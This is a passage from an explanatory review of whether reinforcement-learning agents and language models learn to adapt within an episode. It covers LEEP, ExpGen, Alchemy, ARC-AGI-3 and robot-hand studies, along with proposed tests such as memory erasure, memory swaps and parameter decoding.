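Moving a little probability from category a to category b raises the term for a at the rate p(a)/π(a)² and lowers the term for b at the rate p(b)/π(b)². These rates must be equal for the best policy, since otherwise a further shift would reduce the total. So p(y)/π(y)² is the same for every category, and π(y) is proportional to √p(y).

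For example, suppose the agent has narrowed a picture down to "shirt" with probability 0.9 and "coat" with probability 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best reactive policy guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and averages 0.6 wrong guesses. Guessing "shirt" 90% of the time, to match the probabilities, averages 1 wrong guess. Elimination averages 0.1. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes when the answer is "coat", so it averages 2 wrong guesses with the 20-step limit.

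### LEEP and random choices

A good policy is random only where the agent is uncertain, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere isn't enough. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns in which the prize is at either the far left or the far right, and a wrong ending sends the agent back to the top. The best reactive policy tosses a coin at the first turn and then keeps going the same way, so it finds the prize on half of its descents. With ten turns, an agent that tosses a coin at every turn finds the prize on one descent in 1,024.

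Their method, LEEP, uses disagreement between policies to detect that uncertainty:

1. Draw four overlapping samples from the training levels.
2. Train one policy on each sample, with a penalty for departing from the combined policy.
3. To combine them, give each action the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

If three policies give all their probability to going left and one gives all of its probability to going right, the combined policy chooses each direction half of the time. Averaging the four would give 75% left and 25% right. LEEP did worse on new mazes when Ghosh and colleagues used the average instead.

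They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, LEEP did better in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In Bigfish it did about as well as PPO, with less variation between runs. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

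LEEP's policies have no memory, so the method improves performance without in-episode adaptation. The agent retains no information from a wrong turn, but it does better because it doesn't have to make the same wrong turn every time.

### ExpGen and deliberate exploration

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced random choices with a policy trained to explore. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten memoryless policies to earn reward and a separate recurrent policy to visit as many different states as possible. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a state where enough of them agree. The researchers set the required number for each game, at six in Maze and eight in Heist.

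The table gives their average scores on new levels after 50 million training steps on 200 levels. In Maze and Heist, 10 is a perfect score.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Dodgeball | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Bigfish | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Miner | 8.8 | 0.8 | 9.5 |

With the usual 25 million steps, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, but it helped little in Dodgeball. LEEP scored low in Miner mainly because it failed to learn the training levels, where it averaged only 1.9. In many other games, methods that teach agents to ignore details such as colours did better than ExpGen with PPO.

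Deliberate exploration was important, as the Maze score dropped from 8.2 to 6.2 when Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploration policy with random actions. Exploration also carried over to new levels far better than reward-seeking did. In Maze, the exploration policy scored only 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while an agent trained on the game's own reward scored 38.8% lower. They suggest this is because a policy trained without the game's reward can't memorize where the reward is in each training level.

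The exploration policy earns more reward the more the current picture differs from earlier ones in the same episode, so it benefits from remembering where it has been, even with the whole maze in view. In Maze, the recurrent version reached over 90% of the score of a hand-written exploration rule, and the researchers found that memory was vital. So an agent can learn to use its history on a fully visible level if the training reward depends on that history.

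### What ordinary training rewards

This is consistent with the theorem that a visible task has an optimal reactive policy. A robot that could read every map would need no memory. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn this policy from a limited number of levels. An agent trained on 200 levels may face a POMDP on the next one, where the best policy it can follow may need memory.

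If an agent can master every training level without adapting, it gets no extra reward for adapting during training, even if adapting would help it later. The objection therefore weakens the claim that agents don't need to adapt to visible tasks, but supports the claim that training on those tasks doesn't teach them to adapt. Supervised meta-learners that memorize their training tasks fail to learn to adapt for the same reason.

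ExpGen compares PPO with and without a recurrent layer on 200 mazes, which is a more direct test than FashionMNIST. The recurrent agent scored 9.5 on the training mazes and 5.4 on new ones, while the memoryless agent scored 9.1 and 5.6. Memory therefore didn't lead the agent to learn a useful way of recovering from its mistakes on new mazes.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, provides further evidence that fixed choices can be harmful on new levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps and tested each in two ways, by drawing actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The results for three of the eight games, averaged over six training runs, were:

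| Game, new levels | Random play | Most probable action | Actions drawn from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 0.60 | 5.93 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 0.45 | 2.88 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 25.79 | 22.89 |

In Miner and Heist, always taking the most probable action was worse than playing at random. A plausible explanation is that the agent repeats a failing route, as the DQN agent repeated a wrong label, but Keshari didn't isolate the cause. These agents had also trained for less time than usual. Drawing actions from the policy instead isn't a general remedy, because it lowered the score in FruitBot. In Heist, it still did no better than random play, which shows that the agents had learned little that applied to new levels. After 25 million steps in a different training set-up, Heist agents scored well above random play on the training levels, but still no better than random play on new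 ones.

*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the argument to language models that reason step by step. It argues that ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model will learn to reconsider its approach, because all the exploring can happen during training. The paper proposes training on a distribution of MDPs consistent with the data, so that changing strategy in response to results earns reward. It also proves that an adaptive policy can achieve exponentially higher expected return at test time than the best reactive policy.

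### Learning from people who cannot see

Designers can also encourage exploration by changing the examples that an agent copies. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing Maze and Heist on 200 levels. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only the area around their character and had to search. The researchers then trained a separate recurrent network to copy each group. Both networks received the whole level as input, so only the behaviour they copied differed.

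The two networks did about equally well on the training levels. On new levels, the one that copied the searching players kept improving, while the other overfitted and became slightly worse. The searching players took 51.6 steps per maze, compared with 28.6 for the players with a full view, so their recordings contained more data. To check whether the extra data explained the result, the researchers trained another network on more than twice as many recordings from players with a full view, and it still overfitted.

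They repeated the experiment with a robot arm that had to insert pegs into matching holes. The training shapes were a square and a star, and the new shapes included a plus and an ellipse. When the human operators could see the hole, the trained robot succeeded in 20% of attempts with the plus and 17% with the ellipse. When software masked the hole in the operators' view, so that they had to feel their way, the robot succeeded in 100% and 96%. The robot received unmasked images in both cases.

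Part of their theoretical bound on the copy's error grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of training tasks and I measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on information about the particular task. Halving I therefore reduces this part as much as doubling m does. But the demonstrator must still be able to do the task. When the researchers instead covered the operators' view in heavy noise, the operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot's success with the plus fell to 21%.

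These networks learned to search because they were trained to predict the next move of a searching player. Predicting that move often requires information about where the player has already looked, even if the whole maze is visible.

### As the number of levels grows

An agent trained on more levels reads new ones more reliably, so it has less to gain from adapting to its own mistakes. In the game with handwritten signs, the value of memory on new signs falls towards zero as q approaches 1. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents in Procgen can need as many as 10,000 training levels to read new ones reliably.

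But more levels can also make adaptation useful during training. If every episode has a new sign, the agent can no longer memorize the signs, so it misreads some of them in training just as it would in a test. While q is 0.8, an agent that never switches doors after a loss misses 1.8 rewards per episode, and training can correct this. A fixed set of levels too large for the network to master would create a similar incentive. The incentive shrinks again as the agent learns to read new signs. The pressure to adapt may therefore be strongest at an intermediate stage, when the agent can't memorize its levels but hasn't yet learned to interpret new ones. Researchers could test this prediction on the FashionMNIST task by giving a recurrent agent its previous guesses and their results, and varying the number of training pictures.

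Hidden tasks are different, because reading an observation better can't supply information it doesn't contain. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers learned new tasks from examples only after training on thousands of tasks. The ExpGen paper reports a similar failure in a recurrent agent trained on too few levels. The agent trained on 128 mazes with invisible walls and goals, so it saw only its own position. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. The researchers conclude that it had memorized routes through the training mazes instead of learning to explore. In principle, such an agent can work out which of the 128 mazes it is in by bumping into walls, then follow a stored route. This counts as in-episode adaptation, but it doesn't help in a new maze.

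## Alchemy and the failure to infer a hidden structure

Hiding a task parameter is not enough to make an agent adapt, even when the agent can't memorize its training tasks. DeepMind built the video game Alchemy to test meta-reinforcement learning. The game has a hidden parameter that changes in every episode and can take more than 160,000 values. Ordinary play provides plenty of evidence about this parameter, and an agent that infers it can nearly double its score. But the agents DeepMind trained did little better than random play.

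### Stones, potions and chemistries

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a game played at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player earns a stone's value by dropping the stone into the cauldron. An episode has ten 60-second attempts, each with new stones and potions.

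The task parameter is the "chemistry", which stays fixed for the whole episode. It determines what each colour of potion does and what each kind of stone is worth. Some regularities hold in every chemistry:

- Stones that look alike have the same value and react in the same way, and potions of the same colour have the same effect.
- Only eight appearances occur in an episode. They form the corners of a cube, and a potion moves a stone along one edge.
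- A given colour of potion always moves stones in the same direction, along parallel edges.
- The colours form three pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. If red potions enlarge stones, green ones shrink them.
- Some edges may be missing, so that a potion does nothing to certain stones.

One corner of the cube is worth 15 points, its three neighbours 1 each, the next three −1 each, and the opposite corner −3. There are 109 possible patterns of edges, 48 ways to assign the potions to directions, and 32 ways to match corners with appearances. Multiplying these gives 167,424 chemistries.

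The regularities never change, so an agent can store them in its weights, but it has to infer the chemistry anew in each episode. Knowing the regularities makes this much faster. If no edges are missing and the agent knows it, three successful experiments, one for each pair of potion colours, reveal what all six colours do. An agent that knew none of the regularities would have to try six colours on eight kinds of stone, or 48 combinations. The first observation shows what three stones are worth, which reveals part of the chemistry, but the agent can learn the potions' effects only by using them.

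### Scores close to random play

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, one using the algorithm IMPALA with an LSTM and the other using VMPO with a transformer. Both could carry what they had learned from one attempt to the next, and both trained for 20 billion steps, or 4.4 million episodes. Another VMPO agent trained on a symbolic version of the game, which lists the features of every stone and potion and lets the agent act by naming a stone and where to put it. The researchers then tested all the agents on 1,000 episodes with their weights fixed.

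Three hand-written players serve as baselines. The oracle is given the chemistry and searches for the best actions. The ideal observer is given only the regularities and maintains a belief state over the possible chemistries. The random heuristic dips stones in random potions until a stone is worth 15 points, then cashes that stone in. If it runs out of potions, it cashes in any stone with a positive value.

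| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

An ideal player scores only about 4 points lower when it doesn't know the chemistry, while the agents score 128 to 144 points below that player. Losses from exploring don't explain this gap, because a single attempt is usually enough to rule out most chemistries. In the two-door game with a safe door, by contrast, searching for the prize could lose more reward than it gained.

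The random heuristic needs no memory, so the best reactive policy earns at least 145.7 and the value of memory is at most about 143 points. Memory may be worth less than that, since a better reactive policy could start with stones that are already worth 1 and need only one more step. But it would still have no way to identify the right potion, so it would probably score well below the ideal observer.

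### An agent that ignores its own evidence

Wang and colleagues analysed why the VMPO agent failed. Poor vision or clumsy movement can't be the main cause, because the agent did no better in the symbolic version. The 3D agents also needed preliminary training, which included practice on one fixed chemistry with extra rewards for using potions. This might have taught them to waste potions, but the symbolic agent scored the same after training from scratch.

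The ideal observer uses fewer potions on its last attempt than on its first, because by then it has learned what they do. The VMPO agent used more potions than the ideal observer on the first attempt and didn't use fewer on later attempts.

The researchers then calculated how many chemistries were still consistent with everything that had happened in an episode. The VMPO agent's actions had ruled out most of them by accident. An ideal reasoner could have worked out much of the chemistry from this evidence, but the agent didn't use it.

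To test whether the agent knew about opposite potions, Wang and colleagues wrote two policies. Both estimated the chemistry from past results and looked one step ahead, but only one accounted for the opposite pairs. The ideal observer's choices fitted the policy that used the pairs. The VMPO agent's choices, like those of the random heuristic, better fitted the policy that ignored them.

The agent's discount factor of 0.99 may explain some of this failure in the 3D version, where an attempt takes 450 agent steps. A reward one attempt later is worth only about 1% as much as an immediate one, so the agent had almost no incentive to experiment for the sake of later attempts. But the agent failed in the symbolic version too, where an attempt takes 20 steps and a reward one attempt later keeps 82% of its value. Discounting also gives the agent no reason to ignore evidence it already has.

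The VMPO agent had useful evidence in its history, unlike an agent that has settled on the safe door, but it had not learned to interpret that evidence.

### Showing the chemistry, or training the network to count

Wang and colleagues next gave the agent various kinds of help to see which would raise its score. In the symbolic version, the results were:

| Help | What the agent still had to do | Result |
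|---|---|---|
| None | Experiment, infer and act | Close to the random heuristic |
| The chemistry as an extra input | Act | Very close to the ideal observer |
| The belief state as an extra input | Experiment and act | Somewhat lower, but far above the agent without help |
| Extra training in counting stones and potions | Experiment, infer and act | Approached the ideal observer |

Showing the agent the chemistry turns Alchemy into a visible task. The score rises because the agent no longer has to infer anything. Consistent with this explanation, it used potions efficiently from the start, and its potion use didn't decline during the episode. This result shows that the agent could act on a known chemistry, but it isn't evidence of adaptation.

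The belief state lists the chemistries that are still possible. It changes only when the agent's actions produce new evidence, so the agent still has to experiment, but it doesn't have to do the inference itself. With this input, the agent used fewer potions as the episode went on, and its choices were consistent with the policy that accounted for opposite pairs. In the 3D version, both extra inputs helped less unless the agent also received the symbolic description of the table, which suggests it had trouble relating the chemistry to its visual input.

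The most informative addition is extra training in counting, in which the network also had to report how many stones of each size, colour, shape and value were on the table, and how many potions of each colour. In the symbolic version, the observation already contains all of this, so the counting gave the network no new information about the chemistry. The agent received no extra input at test time, yet it approached the ideal observer's score and used fewer potions in later attempts.

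The two symbolic agents, with and without this training, faced the same hidden tasks and earned the same rewards for the same actions, so they had the same incentive to infer the chemistry. One learned to adapt, so a network of this kind could evidently infer the chemistry, but training did not find that solution for the other agent.

Having the network predict the chemistry itself helped less, slowed training, and gave more variable results. Wang and colleagues suggest that this prediction may be as hard as playing well, while counting is easy to learn and gives the network a useful description of the table.

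### Learning to predict the game, then planning

In *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) recorded a million episodes of random play in symbolic Alchemy and trained a transformer to predict each next observation and reward from the history of the episode. Before every move, a planner used this network to simulate the results of possible actions.

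The transformer had to infer the chemistry to predict what a potion would do. Unlike an agent learning from rewards, it received the correct answer after every prediction. The score depended heavily on how many expansions the planner simulated per move. With 100 expansions, the score was 79.3, far worse than the random heuristic. It rose to 161.8 with 500, 207.1 with 1,250 and 251.5 with 10,000.

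The network's weights stayed fixed during play, so the better scores are good evidence that it adapted within episodes. They also suggest that a network learns to infer the chemistry more easily from prediction than from reward. Pinon and colleagues conclude that learning to learn might need explicit modelling and planning. The agent that learned to count is a counterexample, at least in Alchemy, because it had no planner and still performed nearly as well as the ideal observer.

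### Language models on Alchemy

Language models start the game with knowledge from other training. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave several models a text version of Alchemy and the full history of the current episode. The revised paper includes models from 2025. Without further help, Gemini 2.5 and, to a lesser extent, o4-mini beat the random heuristic, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o did not.

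None of the four models improved significantly between the first attempt and the last five. Gemini didn't because it had already done well on the first. But a lack of improvement is weak evidence against adaptation in this game. The ideal observer scores about 4 points less per episode than the oracle. Even if it lost all of those points on the first attempt, it would start at 86% of the oracle's score and could improve by only about 14 percentage points. This test, with ten episodes per model, could easily miss a change of that size.

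When the prompt included the regularities, all four models scored higher, and Gemini and Claude improved significantly during the episode. When the researchers instead asked the models after each attempt to summarize what they had learned, scores also rose, though less, and every model except o4-mini improved significantly. The summaries contained only information already in the history. As with the VMPO agent, the evidence was available, and the models did better when they were made to organize it.

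In a simpler game, the models had to find out which feature of an object brought a reward. Most of them chose test objects that were nearly as informative as possible, so in Alchemy they probably struggled more with combining evidence than with gathering it.

Sawyer and colleagues also changed the chemistry without warning after ten attempts. With summaries and some of the regularities, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully. ChatGPT-4o had learned the first chemistry but did no better than the random heuristic on the second. Without this help, Gemini's and Claude's scores fell sharply after the change.

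These models had not trained on Alchemy as the VMPO agent had, but the game's code and rules have been public since 2021 and may have been in their training text. Their scores therefore can't show that they discovered the regularities themselves.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark poses a similar problem, but its rules vary much more. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. Each game has several levels that build on the same rules, so a game corresponds to an episode and its levels to successive, harder attempts. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely the first time they played.

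The score rewards players that find the rules quickly. If people take h actions to finish a level and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus if it takes fewer actions than people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. The failure of the 2021 agents on Alchemy is therefore weak evidence of what current systems can do.

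The difference between the two harnesses is evidence about memory. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the other harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3% when OpenAI's own set-up kept it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's own account is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

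A model that can infer rules can still score low. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these text games, although its preview version had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. The text games are not exact copies, and clearing levels is easier than clearing them efficiently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the low score was partly due to difficulty reading the grids. In Alchemy, by contrast, replacing pictures with symbols made no difference to the VMPO agent's performance.

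The foundation disagrees that perception is the limit. It points to one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. However, that harness lets the model run code on its past observations, which may have helped it read them. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without the harness.

### What the scores can show about training

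A high score on unfamiliar games with undisclosed rules is good evidence that a system can work out rules by playing. It doesn't show how the system acquired that ability, because the companies don't disclose everything their models trained on.

They may have trained on many similar games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, because it wants to measure general intelligence. If the claim about hidden variants is right, such training should teach an agent to adapt, because the agent would be learning across many tasks whose rules it had to discover.

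Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July 2026, illustrates the difficulty. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, but there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

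A player that can state the rules before its first move has recognized the game without experimenting, much as an agent can recognize a training level by its wallpaper.

Even if a language model never trained on similar games, it may have had plenty of practice with hidden parameters. A model that learns to fix programs, for instance, often has to run them to find out what is wrong. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not evidence that training on visible tasks alone can produce adaptation. Agents whose training tasks are known provide better evidence about what training has to contain. These include the Alchemy agents and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which did learn to discover hidden rules.

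The foundation's competition may offer more such cases. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, Faisal (2026) writes that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%. The winning solutions are open source, so researchers can examine how much of that score came from training on similar games and how much from search or learning during play.

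## Testing whether an agent adapts within an episode

An agent can score highly without adapting. In the two-door game, an agent can win all ten prizes by reading a permanent sign (version A) or by remembering a sign it saw once (version C). An agent that has to find the prize by trial (version B) averages 9.5, and one that always takes a safe door can score even higher without learning anything. To tell such agents apart, researchers have to interfere with an agent's memory, the evidence or the task, and compare the result with what they would expect if the agent were adapting.

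The table gives the expected number of prizes for three agents. The first follows the permanent sign and stores nothing. The second tries a door, stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. The third stores the sign and ignores rewards. Mid-episode interventions come after the fifth attempt.

| Test | Follows the sign (A) | Tries a door (B) | Remembers the sign (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
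| Train an agent without memory instead | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Erase the memory | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Insert a memory from an episode where the other door won | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Show the rewards from another episode | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Move the prize to the other door | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Decode the winning door from the memory | Impossible | Possible after the first attempt | Possible from the start |
| Compare the first and last attempts | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

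### Training an agent without memory

The simplest test is to compare the recurrent agent with a feedforward agent trained on the same tasks. If the recurrent agent scores clearly higher, its memory is useful. But the difference is 4.5 prizes in both version B and version C, so the test can't distinguish inferring the winning door from remembering it. Memory can also help an agent estimate speeds or average out sensor noise, neither of which requires a task parameter. A tie is ambiguous too, as the Procgen comparisons showed, because the recurrent agent may have failed to learn to use its memory.

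### Erasing the memory

Researchers can also reset the hidden state to its starting value midway through an episode and leave everything else unchanged. An agent that had inferred the task parameter should do worse for a while, then recover as it gathers the evidence again. In version B, the agent has to guess once more and loses half a prize on average. In version C, it can't recover because the sign is gone.

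This works well with the doors because the agent returns to the same place after each attempt, and every episode in version B begins with an empty memory and two closed doors. In most tasks, though, the network has had an empty memory only in starting positions. If researchers erase a walking robot's memory in mid-stride, the robot may stumble simply because it never had an empty memory in that situation during training. Erasing the memory also removes everything else the network had stored, such as how fast each leg was moving. A robot with no task parameter to infer could therefore show the same dip and recovery.

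Li and colleagues tried a milder disturbance, adding random noise to the hidden states of their maze and Procgen agents. In most environments the hidden state soon returned to the loop it had been following, though in BossFight and BigFish this could take much longer. Either the current observations or the undamaged part of the memory could have restored the loop, so the recovery doesn't show where the agent kept its information about the level.

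### Swapping memories

A sharper test is to replace the agent's hidden state with one from an episode with a different task parameter. The researchers run the agent in versions A and B of the task until it has had time to learn, then swap the two hidden states at a moment when the observations match. The network produced both hidden states in normal play, so neither is unfamiliar. Suppose the left door won in version A. An agent with that memory in version B sees two closed doors, as it often did in training, and encounters nothing unusual until it opens the left door and finds it empty.

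We can also predict the effect of a swap more specifically than the effect of erasure, which should make the agent do worse in some way. After a swap, the agent should open the door that won in the other episode. Its first choice after the swap is the most informative, because later choices depend on how the network responds to an unexpected result. The 8.5 in the table assumes that the agent switches after a loss.

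The test needs a control in which the two episodes have the same task parameter. If the swap harms performance only when the parameters differ, the harm comes from information about the parameter. With a robot, posture and speed should also match between the two episodes, because the swap transfers any stored information about those too.

Researchers could also move the prize and insert a memory that fits its new position. An agent that relies on its memory should then perform as well as it did before the move. This would show that the agent did worse when only the prize moved because its memory was outdated, not because the task was harder.

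Li and colleagues came close to a memory swap in their maze experiment when they replaced an agent's empty hidden state with one from an agent that already had a good route. Also using hidden states from other mazes would show whether the agent follows the route stored in its new memory, even where that route is wrong.

A memory swap shows that an agent acts on stored information, but not how the agent obtained that information. The agent in version C also acts on the inserted memory, although it never learned anything from its rewards.

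### False rewards and a moving prize

To test whether the agent learns from its rewards, researchers can show it rewards from another of its episodes. The sequence looks normal but no longer depends on what the agent does. As with withheld rewards, this lowers the score to 5 in version B but has no effect on an agent that only remembers the sign. Shuffling the rewards within one episode is a weaker test here, because nearly all of a successful agent's rewards are 1, so reordering them changes little. Either method can miss adaptation if the observations also reveal the outcome. For example, a robot that feels its foot slip can learn that the floor is slippery without a reward.

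Changing the parameter midway through an episode tests whether the agent can revise what it has learned. A drop in performance shows only that the agent's old behaviour no longer fits, so recovery matters more. But recovery isn't evidence of adaptation if the observation shows the new parameter, as when the sign in version A moves with the prize. Failure to recover is also ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to handle a change it never encountered in training, or the new variant may be harder. Researchers can check whether the variant is harder by comparing the agent with others that faced it from the start.

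### Decoding the parameter

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the task parameter from hidden states recorded over many episodes. If the classifier's accuracy on new episodes starts at chance and rises as the agent acts, the agent's memory is accumulating information about the parameter. In version B, accuracy should rise from 50% to 100% after the first attempt.

However, a recurrent network's activations keep traces of past observations, and a classifier may decode the parameter from traces that don't affect the agent's choices. Failure to decode the parameter is also inconclusive. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot's learned summary of its history can encode how its behaviour should change without accurately recovering friction or payload.

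### Comparing early and late attempts

An agent that learns should improve during an episode, but an agent that only remembers a route may improve too. In Alchemy, the number of potions an agent used was more informative than its score. Averages over many episodes can also improve without any learning if the difficult episodes end early.

Suppose a robot hand turns each of many cubes repeatedly. Half of the cubes are easy and take 4 seconds per turn. The other half are difficult and take 8 seconds, and the hand drops them after each turn with probability one half. The first turn takes 6 seconds on average. By the fifth, only one in sixteen of the difficult cubes is still being turned, so the average is about 4.2 seconds, even though the hand has learned nothing about any cube.

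### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

An early study in robotics combined four of these tests. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent to control a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the agent only had to move the cube. The agent trained entirely in simulation, starting in a single environment. As it improved, an algorithm widened the ranges of the physical parameters, a method called automatic domain randomization. By the end, the cube's width varied from 49 to 66 millimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The agent never received these values. On the real hand, the best agent completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials.

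To test for adaptation, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the agent had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took the longest. The agent sped up over the next few flips and eventually took about 4 seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds less than at the start. To avoid bias from difficult episodes ending early, they calculated these times only from trials that reached 50 flips.

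They then intervened after the 10th and 30th flips in three ways:

- Erasing the hidden state made the next flip slower, after which the agent sped up again. It took less time than on its first flip of the trial and almost never failed.
- Drawing new values for all the physical parameters also slowed the agent temporarily, and it failed more often than after erasure.
- Disabling a random joint caused a jump in failures, which then became less frequent. The agent never quite caught up with agents that had a broken joint from the beginning.

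The first result also shows that part of the 1.6-second improvement did not come from learning the physics. Each trial began with the cube in a random position, but by the 10th flip it was already well positioned in the hand. Akkaya and colleagues give this as the reason for the smaller slowdown after erasure. Some of that slowdown may come from the unfamiliar combination of an empty memory and a cube in mid-manipulation.

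The failure rates are harder to interpret than the times, because they include trials that ended early. By the 10th flip, many of the most difficult simulations had already ended. New physical parameters would raise the average difficulty again, so failures could rise and then fall even for an agent that learned nothing. The same could happen with broken joints if breaking an important joint ended a trial quickly.

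Akkaya and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agent didn't catch up with the others after its joint broke. Its memory may have become too fixed on what it had learned with a working hand, or it may have needed more time, since the other agents had done at least ten more flips with a broken joint.

Next, they trained a small classifier to predict from the agent's hidden state whether a parameter was above or below average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial. Within seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size, but only 50 to 60% of the time for its mass. An agent trained to reorient a plain block stored more information about mass. This is perhaps because it tossed the block, while the Rubik's Cube agent moved its cube more carefully.

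When the classifier predicted which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size, its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2.1 bits in under five seconds, then levelled off near 2 bits. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps only as much information as it needs. That is plausible, but a better classifier might have found more information.

Another comparison covered four block-turning agents, each trained on a wider range of parameters than the last. The classifier's accuracy for block size rose from 68% to 83%. This fits the idea that more hidden variation encourages agents to infer the parameters, although among the first three agents, those with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

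Together, the results are good evidence that the agent collected information about the physics and probably used it. A more direct test of whether it used the information would have been to swap the agent's memories between episodes with a large cube and a small cube, then check whether the hand gripped the large cube as if it were small.

OpenAI's earlier block-turning study, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), compared an LSTM agent with feedforward agents, which have no memory. On the real hand, the LSTM agent achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 3 to 3.5 for the feedforward agents, which often got stuck. When the simulation had no randomization, both kinds of agent learned equally fast and performed equally well. Memory therefore helped only when the simulation varied, as the claim about hidden variants predicts. But the randomization also added sensor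 noise and other effects, and memory could help an agent cope with those even if it identified no fixed parameter. Each network's simulation curve also came from a single training run.

### Memory in recent robots

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still compare robots with and without memory, but robots can gain many of the reported benefits without identifying a task parameter.

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) comes closest to the broken-joint test. In it, a four-legged robot keeps walking after a knee joint loses power. The researchers gave the network between one and seven observations at a time. Adding a single past observation gave most of the improvement, and more history added little. Two successive observations may be enough to reveal a joint that no longer responds, in which case the robot barely needs a memory.

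In *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026), a real robot hand turned a cube at 9.3 rotations per minute with a transformer, 7.0 with an LSTM and 5.1 with a feedforward network. The paper attributes the difference to how well each network estimates the state of the cube from the joint sensors. That state changes as the cube turns, and the comparison used only one size of cube, so it doesn't test whether the hand adapted to different cubes.

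Memory can also help a robot cope with sensor noise. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), the feedforward network's gait became unstable sooner than the LSTM's as noise in the joint sensors increased. The benefit of memory can also depend on the training objective. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a feedforward network came within 3 to 7% of an LSTM's energy use. But with an additional objective called AMP, the feedforward network got stuck in over 85% of tests, compared with under 20% for the LSTM. The paper suggests that this objective requires the robot to coordinate its movements over time.

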